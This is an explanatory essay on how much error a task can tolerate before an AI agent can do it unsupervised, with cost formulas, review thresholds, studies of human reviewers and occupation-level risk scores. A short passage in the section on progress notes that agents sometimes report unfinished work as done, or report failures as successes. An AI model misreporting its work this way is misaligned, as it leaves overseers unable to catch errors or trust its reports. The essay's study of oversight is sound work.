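# How much error a task can tolerate before an AI agent can do it alone

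## What error tolerance is and why it limits autonomy

A task's error tolerance is the highest error rate at which having an AI agent do the task unchecked is still the best available option. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking a series of actions with tools, such as searching a database, editing a file or moving money. Agents fail at some of what they attempt. How much failure an employer can accept depends heavily on the work, so an agent that is ready to work alone in one job may be far from ready in another.

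### One agent in three jobs

Suppose an agent succeeds on 95 percent of its attempts, whatever the job. Out of every thousand attempts it gets fifty wrong.

If the agent drafts marketing copy, the fifty failures are weak slogans and product descriptions in the wrong tone, and a marketer reviewing the drafts rejects each one in a minute or so. Even if the copy went straight onto a website, most of the bad lines would do no harm. The non-profit Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* includes this kind of work, such as writing bios and web pages, in its examples of low-stakes tasks.

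If the same agent answered refund requests, its mistakes could cost the company money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a traveller could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days, but the airline's policy allowed no claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and it may have been much simpler than an agent, but a wrong answer costs the same from either. If all fifty wrong answers in every thousand requests ended this way, the company would pay about C$40,600. Few customers go to a tribunal over a fare, so the real figure would be lower,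 but somebody in the company would still have to justify it.

A 5 percent error rate that is harmless in marketing and costly in customer service would be a disaster in bank transfers. Banks in the United States pay one another through Fedwire, and the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Transfer System* (2014) describes such a payment as "final and irrevocable" once the receiving bank has the credit. The average transfer in 2013 was about $5.4 million. Fifty transfers of that size to the wrong accounts would misdirect $270 million. Fedwire handled roughly 535,000 payments on an average day that year, so a 5 percent error rate would mean nearly 27,000 wrong payments a day.

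### What counts as an error, and what it costs

The success rate is the share of attempts at a task that meet its stated standard, and the error rate is the share that don't. The standard has to cover how the agent did the work as well as the result, so an agent that issues the right refund but discloses another customer's records has not succeeded. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that feeds the model its context, calls the tools and keeps track of what has happened. A success rate therefore describes the model and harness together, and the same model may have a different rate in a different harness. The paper also distinguishes an error, which is any deviation in the state of the work, from a failure, which violates the specification of the service. Under those definitions, an agent that sends a malformed command, notices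 and corrects it has made an error but has not failed. In what follows, an error is an attempt that missed its standard, which is closer to what the paper calls a failure.

Errors do most of their damage when they take effect before any person or machine notices them. These are uncaught errors, and the loss per error is the average cost of one, including repair, liability and harm to other people.

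The words "average" and "other" in that definition need care. The median Fedwire payment in 2013 was about $19,900, but the mean was some 270 times larger because a small share of enormous payments made up most of the total. A bank that estimated its average loss per error from a typical payment would therefore badly underestimate it. The word "other" matters because a company that counts only its own losses, and ignores those of its customers and bystanders, will overestimate the task's error tolerance.

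Unsupervised deployment means that the agent's output or action takes effect without a person checking it first. Most arrangements in practice stop short of this. In partial automation, the AI does part of a task and people do or check the rest. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, treat automation as a continuous scale from human labour alone to full automation, and assume that the firm chooses the cheapest point on it. They expect many firms to choose partial automation because good accuracy may be cheap, but the cost rises steeply as accuracy approaches perfection.

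An agent can be allowed more errors when a person reviews its work. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a set of recommendations on agent reliability, suggests that moderate reliability may be enough for coding assistants because a person reads the output. For automation, such as customer service and database management, it calls 90 percent success with unpredictable failures "unacceptable". That seems too strong as a general rule, because whether 90 percent is acceptable depends on the harm the failures cause. An agent that sorted newsletter sign-ups by region could misplace one in ten without doing much harm.

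### The four features that set a task's tolerance

*Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) suggests that people's willingness to accept imperfect output depends on the stakes, whether a mistake can be reversed, and how much effort checking takes. The other feature that matters is how often people make the same mistake themselves.

The more harm an error does, the fewer errors a task can tolerate. That harm is not always proportional to the size of the mistake, as a payment error at Citibank shows. On August 11, 2020, staff working for Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to the lenders on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. They also sent $894 million in principal, which was not due for three years. According to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), managers for about two hundred of the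 lenders returned some $385 million when Citibank asked, but ten others refused to return about $500 million. The loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so they had a strong incentive to keep the money. Citibank sued within a week, lost at trial, and won its appeal more than two years after the transfer.

The other error was about ninety thousand times larger. According to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, which cites the *Financial Times*, the bank credited a customer with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the mistake. A third noticed it an hour and a half after the payment went through, and the bank reversed the entry some hours later. Strictly speaking, this error was also uncaught, because the credit reached the account before anyone noticed. It cost almost nothing because no money had left the bank and the entry could be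 undone.

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) proposes that a team should justify using an agent at all before it builds one, and lists conditions that disqualify an agent however good the rest of the case is, including irreversible or high-stakes actions and outcomes that nobody can verify. It makes more sense to treat irreversibility as something that raises the loss per error, often by a lot, than to ban all irreversible actions. Sending a communication is irreversible, as Partnership on AI notes, but an agent that sends a meeting reminder to the wrong colleague has done no lasting damage. The objection to unverifiable outcomes is stronger, because if nobody can tell an agent's successes from its failures, nobody can know its error rate or compare it with the tolerance.

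How easily someone can notice an error depends on when they look and what they know. Citibank had a "six-eye" procedure that required three people to approve each transaction. All three reviewers of the Revlon payment believed that ticking one box in the payment software would keep the principal inside the bank, but the manual required ticking three. Because they shared this false belief, the extra reviewers added almost no protection. The software warned that funds would leave the bank, but it gave no amount, and some funds were supposed to leave. The next morning, about fifteen hours too late, one of the same employees ran a routine comparison of credits and debits and quickly saw what had happened.

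Some refund errors are hard to detect. If a customer is wrongly told that no refund is due, they may go away without complaining, as someone wrongly promised money would, and the company never learns of the mistake. Errors in marketing copy are easier to catch because a reviewer can check the copy by reading it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the need to check AI work will limit autonomy more over time. In its account, the cost to automate falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost to verify rises where feedback is slow and experts are scarce. Checking some tasks may therefore be possible but not worth paying for. The paper predicts that firms in that position will deploy AI anyway and let hidden risks build up. This prediction about incentives does not raise the amount of error any task can tolerate, but it suggests that firms may exceed that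 amount without knowing it.

Error tolerance also depends on the human error rate, because the alternative to an agent is usually a person who also makes mistakes, like the people who misread the manual at Citibank. If clerks mishandle 6 percent of refund requests and cost more per request, an agent that mishandles 5 percent is an improvement, provided its mistakes are no worse than theirs. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), which treats an agent's autonomy as something an organisation budgets for, calls ignoring this comparison "under-delegation", which means paying an expensive engineer to do repetitive, well-verified work that an agent could safely do. According to the paper, the opposite mistake, over-delegation, comes from giving agents work that is hard to verify or whose failures spread widely.

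To meet the definition, an agent working alone must be the best available way to do the task. An agent that does the task better than the clerks may still fall short, because a clerk working with the agent may, for now, do it even better.

Volume is not one of these features because it increases both errors and savings. A bank that makes ten times as many transfers at the same error rate will suffer ten times as many errors but also save ten times as much labour, so the break-even point for a single transfer stays roughly the same. Volume still greatly affects the bank's total losses and whether it could survive a day of unusually heavy losses.

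### Tasks and occupations

Error tolerance is a property of individual tasks, and it can vary widely among the tasks in one occupation. The standard US inventory of occupations and their tasks is O*NET, a database the Department of Labor keeps current through continuing surveys of workers, with some help from experts on particular occupations. Li and colleagues count 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks in it, an average of about 18.5 tasks per occupation.

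The imaginary agent above did only one of the tasks in customer service, and the job as a whole has no single tolerable error rate. According to O*NET OnLine, customer service representatives keep records of their conversations with customers, refund money, adjust bills and solicit sales of new services. Some also review insurance policies to decide whether a particular loss is covered. A mistake in the call notes is a nuisance that the next representative can fix, but a wrong decision on insurance cover may leave a family to pay for its own roof.

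An agent that meets a task's error tolerance does not necessarily take over that task from the person who does it now. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes jobs as bundles of tasks whose boundaries depend on a trade-off between the gains from specialising and the costs of coordinating. AI can split and regroup these bundles even without fully automating any task. Citing work by Garicano, Li and Wu, the paper adds that AI can remove a task that is only loosely connected to the others, leaving a narrower human job, but that the bundle may stay whole when its tasks depend on one another. For example, a representative who has to understand a complaint in order to decide the refund may keep doing both, even if an agent is very good at deciding refunds.

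### Thresholds from cost, law and trust

So far, a task's error tolerance has depended on costs. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) uses the expected cost of failure to find the success rate at which an agent becomes a better choice than a chat assistant, and a simple break-even formula gives a similar threshold for unsupervised work in general. These thresholds change with the costs, so a task can tolerate more errors if they become cheaper to repair.

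A legal threshold stays the same until someone changes the rule. A regulator may set a maximum error rate, or may require a qualified person to sign off on each decision, which rules out unsupervised work even for an agent that never errs. The law can also hold a company liable for an agent's errors. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told customers, but a tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. Such a ruling increases the company's loss per error but sets no limit on errors.

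Users have their own thresholds for error, which may not match those set by costs or the law. Besanson and Todeschini point to two well-known and opposite habits. In algorithm aversion, people who have seen an algorithm make even a small error abandon it for human forecasters who do worse. In automation bias, people rely on an automated aid more than it deserves. Customers may therefore abandon an agent that is cheaper and more accurate than the staff it replaced, or keep trusting one that should have been switched off. Distrust can delay a deployment that the costs would justify, and misplaced trust is not evidence that a task can tolerate the errors.

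### Two questions about progress

Estimating when agents' success rates will reach these thresholds requires knowing the error tolerance of particular tasks, agents' success rates on those same tasks, and roughly how fast those rates are rising.

The other question is whether an agent that fails less often also reports more of its failures. Agents sometimes report that they finished work when they did not, and an agent's own report can be the easiest way to notice an error. Suppose the agent with the 95 percent success rate stops and reports the problem in four out of five failures, before anything takes effect. Only 1 percent of its attempts then end in an uncaught error. For an agent that succeeds 98 percent of the time but reports every failure as a success, the figure is 2 percent. If a bank has no other check and loses a similar amount from each error, it should prefer the agent with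 the 95 percent success rate.

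## Calculating how much error a task can tolerate

The two main alternatives to an agent working alone are having a person do the task and having a person review the agent's work. Comparing the cost of working alone with the cost of each alternative, errors included, gives an error rate that the agent must stay below. The task's error tolerance is the lower of these two rates.

### The agent against a person

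Say a person costs h each time they do a task and gets it wrong at rate e, and every uncaught error costs L. The task then costs h + eL on average. An agent that costs a per attempt and succeeds at rate p has an error rate of 1 − p, so its average cost is a + (1 − p)L. The agent is cheaper if

a + (1 − p)L < h + eL

Subtracting a from both sides and dividing by L gives

1 − p < e + (h − a)/L

The right-hand side, called the replacement threshold, is the human error rate plus an allowance for the money the agent saves. A cheaper agent can make errors more often than the person it replaces and still be worth using. The allowance shrinks as L grows, so when errors are extremely expensive, the agent has to be about as accurate as the person. The cost a applies only to an agent of a particular accuracy, because more accurate agents usually cost more.

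### The agent against a reviewed agent

Now suppose a reviewer looks at everything the agent does, at a cost of r per attempt, and catches a share c of its errors before they take effect. A person redoes the failed work correctly, at cost h. The errors that slip past the reviewer still cost L each, so the average cost is

a + r + (1 − p)(ch + (1 − c)L)

Without the reviewer, the cost is a + (1 − p)L. The difference between the two is what review is worth: it saves (1 − p)c(L − h) and costs r. Dropping it pays only when

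1 − p < r / (c(L − h))

This is the review threshold. It applies only to failures the agent does not report, because a failure reported in time leads to a redo rather than L.

The review threshold is often the stricter of the two because replacing a person saves a whole wage, while removing the agent's reviewer saves only the cost of a check, which is usually much less. When L is much larger than h, the review threshold is lower whenever r/c is less than h − a + eL. A cheap check that catches most errors easily meets that condition.

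*The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, contrasts extracting fields from a document, where checking takes far less effort than doing the work, with judgement-heavy tasks, where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. Having a person review the agent's work saves little effort on judgement-heavy tasks, so the main alternative to letting the agent work alone is having a person do the task.

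*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reaches a similar threshold in minutes instead of dollars, and lets the worker choose how long to check. It treats checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up an error. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with later if it gets through, checking takes more time than it saves once fewer than about 0.85 percent of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, a worker who knows how often the AI errs and checks for the best length of time lets through errors in about 0.85 percent of drafts. A better AI therefore shortens the checking but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, until it is good enough that nobody needs to check it. The exact figure depends on Lijo's assumptions about how searches go, but the result explains how an employer could buy a much better agent and see no fall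 in complaints.

### A support reply and a payment

The inputs in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

| | Support reply | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Human cost (h) | $5 | $20 |
| Agent cost (a) | $0.20 | $1 |
| Loss per uncaught error (L) | $50 | $10,000 |
| Human error rate (e) | 3% | 0.1% |
| Review cost (r) | $1 | $5 |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches (c) | 80% | 90% |
| Replacement threshold | 12.6% | 0.29% |
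| Review threshold | 2.8% | 0.056% |

For the support reply, the agent saves $4.80 per attempt, which is 9.6 percent of the $50 loss. Adding the human error rate of 3 percent gives a replacement threshold of 12.6 percent. The review threshold is $1 / (0.8 × $45), or 2.8 percent. For the payment, the $19 saving is 0.19 percent of the loss, and adding the human error rate of 0.1 percent gives a replacement threshold of 0.29 percent. The review threshold is $5 / (0.9 × $9,980), or 0.056 percent.

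An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time therefore beats the person at support replies but should not yet work alone. A reply costs $6.50 from a person, $2.70 from the agent alone and $1.90 from the agent with a reviewer. The replacement threshold would become the stricter one only if review cost more than about $4.54, almost as much as writing the reply from scratch.

The same agent should not make payments. Each payment would cost $501 if the agent worked alone, nearly all of it in losses, and $56.90 with a reviewer, compared with $30 for a clerk.

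The payment's tolerance of 0.056 percent allows one error in about 1,800 payments. The clerk makes one in every thousand, which is also too many. Reviewing the clerk's payments would cut their average cost from $30 to about $26. A bank with these costs should therefore review the payments of any worker, human or AI, until that worker's error rate falls below 0.056 percent.

L needs the most care of all the inputs because it is usually the hardest to estimate and the review threshold is almost inversely proportional to it. If a bad payment really costs $100,000, the tolerance is about 0.0056 percent.

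The formula also leaves out the times when reviewers change output that was already correct. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends recording how often this happens. If the support reviewer sends back 5 percent of good replies and each rewrite costs $5, review becomes more expensive and the tolerance rises from 2.8 to about 3.4 percent.

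### Handing over single cases

Both thresholds use the agent's average error rate, but an agent may be almost certain about one customer's refund and close to guessing about another's. If its confidence scores reliably distinguish such cases, people can handle the doubtful ones and leave the rest to the agent.

The standard rule for how much error to tolerate comes from a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A classifier can answer or decline. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a smaller amount d for declining, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − d. If d is 0.2, for example, that chance must be above 80 percent.

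The same reasoning works for an agent that has just finished a case and has a chance s of having got it right. Accepting the work costs (1 − s)L on average. Giving the case to a person costs h + eL. The agent's own cost has dropped out, because the employer has already paid it. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

s < 1 − e − h/L

which is 87 percent for the support reply and 99.7 percent for the payment.

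The review threshold now applies to each case separately. With the costs in the table, a support reply should go out unchecked if its chance of being right is above 97.2 percent. A reviewer should check it if the chance is between about 61 and 97.2 percent, and a person should write a new reply if the chance is lower.

This can let an agent work alone on part of a task even though it fails the test for the whole task. Suppose the agent with 95 percent success is right 99 percent of the time on four-fifths of support requests and 79 percent of the time on the rest, and the employer can use the agent's confidence to tell the two groups apart. The error rate on the easier group is 1 percent, well within the tolerance, so the employer can send those replies unchecked and have a reviewer read the others. The average cost falls to $1.39, compared with $1.90 for reviewing everything and $2.70 for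 reviewing nothing.

This works only if the agent is more confident about some answers than others. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and cases below a chosen cut-off went to human review. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 percent of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5 percent of the time. To meet a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 percent. Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of human review. The target was modest, since it allows up to 24 percent of audits to be wrong.

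Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are known. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of the cut-off each case falls on. That helps when the cut-off is 80 percent, but much less with payments, where the cut-off for skipping review is about 99.94 percent. An agent that reported 99.95 percent confidence but was right 99.5 percent of the time would make ten times as many errors as the bank expected. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule did poorly when the probability estimates were very inaccurate.

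A single cut-off doesn't suit every case, because both the loss from an error and the cost of handing over can vary within a task. A dropped minus sign on a bank statement, for example, matters more than a misspelled description. Handing over a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those same cases, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves. The reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this, because cases that confuse an agent may well confuse people too.

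### Losses that an average hides

Rare disasters can account for most of L, just as a few enormous transfers account for most of Fedwire's average payment. Suppose 999 of every thousand payment errors cost $10,000 each and the other one costs $20 million. The average loss is then almost $30,000, and the tolerance falls from 0.056 to 0.019 percent. If a bank estimated L from its last 200 errors, there would be an 82 percent chance that none of them was a $20 million error, in which case the bank would set its limit three times too high.

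Even a correct average is not enough for a company that could not survive the worst case, because a certain loss of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million have the same average. For a similar reason, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint. An agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1 percent could still have a good average. Chatrath and colleagues include an optional cap on tail losses, such as the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. More crudely, a bank can send every payment above a certain amount to a person, which removes the largest losses from the agent's share of the work and so raises the tolerance for error in the rest.

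Copies of one agent may all misread a refund policy in the same way, whereas a thousand clerks would misread it in different ways. If a company sends 10,000 support replies a day with a 2 percent error rate and the errors are independent, it sends about 200 bad replies every day. If the errors all come from a shared fault that spoils every reply on one day in fifty, the average is still 200 a day, but each faulty day produces 10,000 bad replies and costs $500,000.

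The break-even formulas give the same answer in both situations as long as L, the loss per error, stays the same, but it may not. Staff who can fix 200 bad replies in a day can't fix 10,000, and if the backlog doubled the loss per error to $100, the tolerance would fall from 2.8 to 1.3 percent. But someone is likely to notice a mass failure quickly, and one correction may fix every copy. Whether repetition lowers the tolerance depends on which effect is larger.

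Errors can also compound. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose mistakes pass through later unreviewed actions, so each unreviewed action does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions grows. Without this effect, the best policy is to review every action if the expected harm from an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. When errors compound, it can be best to review only some actions. In one example, the harm is a third of the review cost, but people should still review about a fifth of the actions. The model is conceptual and its numbers are not estimates, but it suggests that an error threshold calculated for isolated tasks will allow too much error in a long chain of them.

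The threshold will also be too high if it leaves out other people's losses. If a bad support reply costs the customer $40 and the company $10, a company that counts only its own loss will calculate a review threshold of 25 percent and stop using reviewers at an error rate nine times what the full $50 loss would justify. Employers and their staff can also bear different shares of the loss. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who saves effort by delegating to an AI that is less accurate than they are, while the institution has more at stake in the result, so delegation can benefit the worker but harm the institution.

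### How many errors reviewers catch

The support and payment examples assumed that reviewers catch 80 or 90 percent of errors. Most experiments have found that people catch far fewer.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 percent. The rate was 17 percent among self-described beginners and 57 percent among advanced programmers, and it ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task. Confidence did not reliably indicate success, since programmers rated theirs at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 misses. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging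 10.8 minutes on tasks where people fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. This suggests that an employer can't raise c without also raising r.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) reports a study in which twelve employees of a large technology firm judged answers from a web-browsing agent. They recognised wrong answers between 39 and 65 percent of the time, depending on how the display summarised the agent's work. The worst display was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Several people accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. The researchers then built a new interface around the most successful display and tested it on twelve people, who found errors faster but no more accurately, and were more confident when they missed one.

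Experts are less likely than novices to be misled by an AI's errors, but they are still misled often. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

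Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors who saw ChatGPT-4o's unaltered suggestions scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic accuracy, while those who saw suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent.

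People who have no duty to review do even worse. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, which they had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In one experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. This measures how readily people rely on AI, and a paid reviewer would probably catch more errors.

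Review can work well, however. *For the record*, a survey of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, a reduction of about seven in eight. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, all but the least experienced removed the false details. One likely reason for the better results is that a doctor who dictated a note already knows what it should say, while someone checking an agent's research has to find out. Even doctors find omissions harder to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

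Reviewers may do even worse in practice than these results suggest, because errors were common in the experiments, affecting 30 percent or more of the material in several of them, while an agent that was nearly ready to work alone would make very few. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises older research showing that human monitors miss more problems as those problems become rarer and the watch goes on longer, and that they check less as a machine becomes more reliable. Dissanayake and colleagues saw attention fade within a single session, although their numbers were small. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

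Lijo isolated the effect of trust by using AI reviewers, whose beliefs are easy to set. Lijo told a reviewer checking figures in a company brief that the drafter made errors one-tenth as often as it really did. The reviewer then checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs, up from none.

When reviewers are inattentive, c falls and the review threshold rises, so a task appears to tolerate more error because its reviewers catch fewer mistakes. With a catch rate of 39 percent, the support reply's tolerance doubles from 2.8 to 5.6 percent. The agent with 95 percent success now costs $2.81 with a reviewer and $2.70 without, so the employer should let it work alone.

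That is sound advice if the reviewer can't improve, since a check that misses most errors isn't worth a dollar. But a reviewer who caught 80 percent would bring the cost down to $1.90, so the employer should try to improve the review before dropping it. Some evidence suggests that reviewers can improve. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 percent. The programmers in Dissanayake's study fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had turned out, although practice may explain part of the gain.

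## How error tolerance differs across occupations

The break-even formula depends on the loss per error, which is hard to estimate even for one task. To compare hundreds of occupations, researchers have used substitutes, such as workers' opinions of how serious a mistake would be, the error rates of current staff, and risk scores from language models.

### How serious a mistake would be

The broadest data come from O*NET surveys, in which workers rate how serious the outcome would usually be if someone in their job made a mistake that they couldn't easily correct, from 1 to 5 (most serious). The average across 894 occupations is 3.03, according to Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, a web page that republishes O*NET data. Family doctors have the highest score, 4.97, followed by emergency doctors at 4.93. Short-term substitute teachers have the lowest, 1.33, just below tutors at 1.38 and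 bartenders at 1.42.

Most of the extremes are unsurprising, but motorcycle mechanics and nuclear reactor operators both score 4.61. A mechanic has good reason to choose a high number, since a badly fitted brake can kill a rider. But a reactor accident could cost thousands of times as much as a motorcycle crash, and the scale stops at 5. The ratings can put occupations in a rough order, but nobody can convert them into the dollar losses the formula requires.

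The question also leaves out how often mistakes are hard to correct. A job in which 99 percent of mistakes are easy to undo could get the same score as one in which none are, although its average loss per error would be far lower. Each occupation gets only one score, so the 4.83 for pharmacists covers both dispensing drugs and ordering stock.

O*NET also asks how important it is to be exact or accurate. The average score is 4.17, according to Singulariki's *Importance of Being Exact or Accurate*, and the lowest for any occupation is 2.32. Workers in a typical job therefore rate accuracy as very important but an uncorrectable mistake as only moderately serious. Employers will learn more about where errors are tolerable by asking staff what happens after a mistake than by asking whether accuracy matters.

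### How accurate workers are now

Li and colleagues collected people's estimates of actual error rates. In July and November 2023 they surveyed 3,778 American adults through Prolific, an online panel. The respondents, whom Li and colleagues call domain experts, needed only two years of work experience and some familiarity with the occupation they chose. The survey covered 461 visual tasks, such as inspecting luggage or identifying animals, across 263 occupations. Each task received at least five answers, and ten on average.

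To find the accuracy each task requires, the survey asked, "What is a typical error rate for employees currently doing this task?" Li and colleagues treat the average answer as the standard an AI must meet to do the task without human help. Their "required accuracy" is therefore an estimate of how well people do the task now. The human error rate, e in the break-even formula, is only one of the inputs to a task's tolerance.

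The survey also asked for the worst error rate at which a worker would still count as qualified, which is closer to a measure of tolerance. The paper doesn't report those answers or the accuracy required for individual tasks or occupations. But the researchers discarded responses in which the typical error rate was not below the worst acceptable one, so every remaining respondent would accept more errors than workers typically make. The standard in the model is therefore stricter than the respondents' own, though the paper doesn't show by how much.

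The standard is harder to meet when a task contains many decisions. A light-truck driver's vehicle inspection, for example, involves about 20 yes-or-no checks. If 5 percent of inspections may contain a mistake, each check can be wrong only about 0.25 percent of the time.

An AI that falls short of the required accuracy can still save labour if a person finishes the work. To estimate how much, Li and colleagues treat a task as a choice among possible answers and measure the uncertainty at the start by its entropy, which is ln n when there are n equally likely answers. The AI removes some of this uncertainty and a person removes the rest, until the work is as accurate as it needs to be. The share of labour saved is

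r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

where H_task is the entropy at the start, H_AI is the uncertainty left after the AI's work, and H_req is the uncertainty left in work of the required accuracy. Full automation means that r has reached its maximum of 1.

Suppose a zoologist has to identify an animal from 500 equally likely species. The starting entropy is about 6.2 nats. If an AI narrows the list to five equally likely species, about 1.6 nats remain. If the required accuracy allows 0.2 nats to remain, the AI has removed 4.6 of the 6.0 nats needed and saved about 77 percent of the labour. But if it had to name a single species, it would be wrong four times out of five. An error rate that rules out unsupervised work can therefore be acceptable in partial automation.

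This calculation assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to remove. The main evidence for this comes from experiments by Hick and Hyman in the 1950s, in which people's reaction times rose linearly with the entropy of a choice. Laboratory reaction times are weak evidence about how long a zoologist takes to identify a rare bird.

The model also assumes that the person always brings the work up to standard, so no extra errors get through. This is optimistic, because reviewers miss many errors. Nor does the model account for how much harm each error causes. If workers make mistakes equally often in two tasks, the required accuracy is the same for both, even if mistakes kill people in one and waste a minute in the other. Li and colleagues leave payoffs that depend on errors to future work.

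### What it costs to reach that accuracy

To estimate the cost of accuracy, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image-recognition model, that is, trained it further on data for a particular task. They did this in 80 settings, varying the model's size, the amount of data, the length of training and the number of possible answers.

Their results imply that a small system would save 80.4 percent of the labour in a task with two possible answers. A system with four times as much data, five times as many training steps and twenty times as many parameters would save 91.1 percent. The computation needed for training grows with steps multiplied by parameters, so the larger system would use a hundred times as much to save about 11 percentage points more. The same increase would have a larger effect on a harder task with 500 possible answers, raising the saving from 35.1 to 75.1 percent.

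In the model, a firm keeps improving its system until a further gain in accuracy would cost more than the labour it saves. If that point comes before the system reaches the required accuracy, partial automation is the cheapest choice. If the fixed costs are larger than any possible saving, the firm should leave the work to people. Li and colleagues assume large fixed costs of $2.14 million to build a system and $295,000 a year to maintain it, figures they adapted from a single IBM forecasting project.

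When each firm builds its own systems, the work worth automating accounts for 10.8 percent of the pay for work computer vision could technically do. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 points of this and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing, because few employ enough people on one visual task to recover the cost.

When all firms use the same system for each task, the share worth automating rises to 99.6 percent, with full automation accounting for 95.8 points. Sharing systems only within narrow industry groups still brings the total to 96.7 percent. The required accuracy is the same, but many more employers split the cost of reaching it.

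The paper concludes that partial automation is often the rational long-run outcome. Its figures support this for firms that build their own systems, but they support full automation when the whole economy shares the cost. A company that rents a general-purpose model already shares the cost of developing it, although it must still pay to connect the model to its own records and software. The 11 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to standardised tasks that a supplier can automate for many customers at once.

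Both figures apply only to computer vision. Even if vision systems were shared across the whole economy, the work worth automating would account for less than 4 percent of all US pay. Li and colleagues expect similar economics for language models, which also give diminishing returns as they grow, but they haven't made estimates for those models. It isn't obvious how to apply their measure of labour saved to an agent that negotiates with a supplier, because such an agent doesn't choose from a fixed list of answers.

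### Rules that limit automation by risk

In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) account directly for the harm errors cause. They used O*NET to break 923 occupations into 2,087 work activities, such as examining a crime scene for evidence. Four language models, each small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards, scored every activity for feasibility and risk.

The feasibility score runs from 0, where a person has to be involved, to 3, where a language model can do the activity without other tools. The risk score runs from 1 to 5. A draft with typos scores 1, losing a single client scores 3, and a lawsuit or major safety incident scores 4. A score of 5 means a failure could endanger someone's life, bankrupt the firm or make it lose its licence.

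A fixed rule turns the two scores into an automation index between 0 and 1:

| Feasibility | Risk 1 or 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
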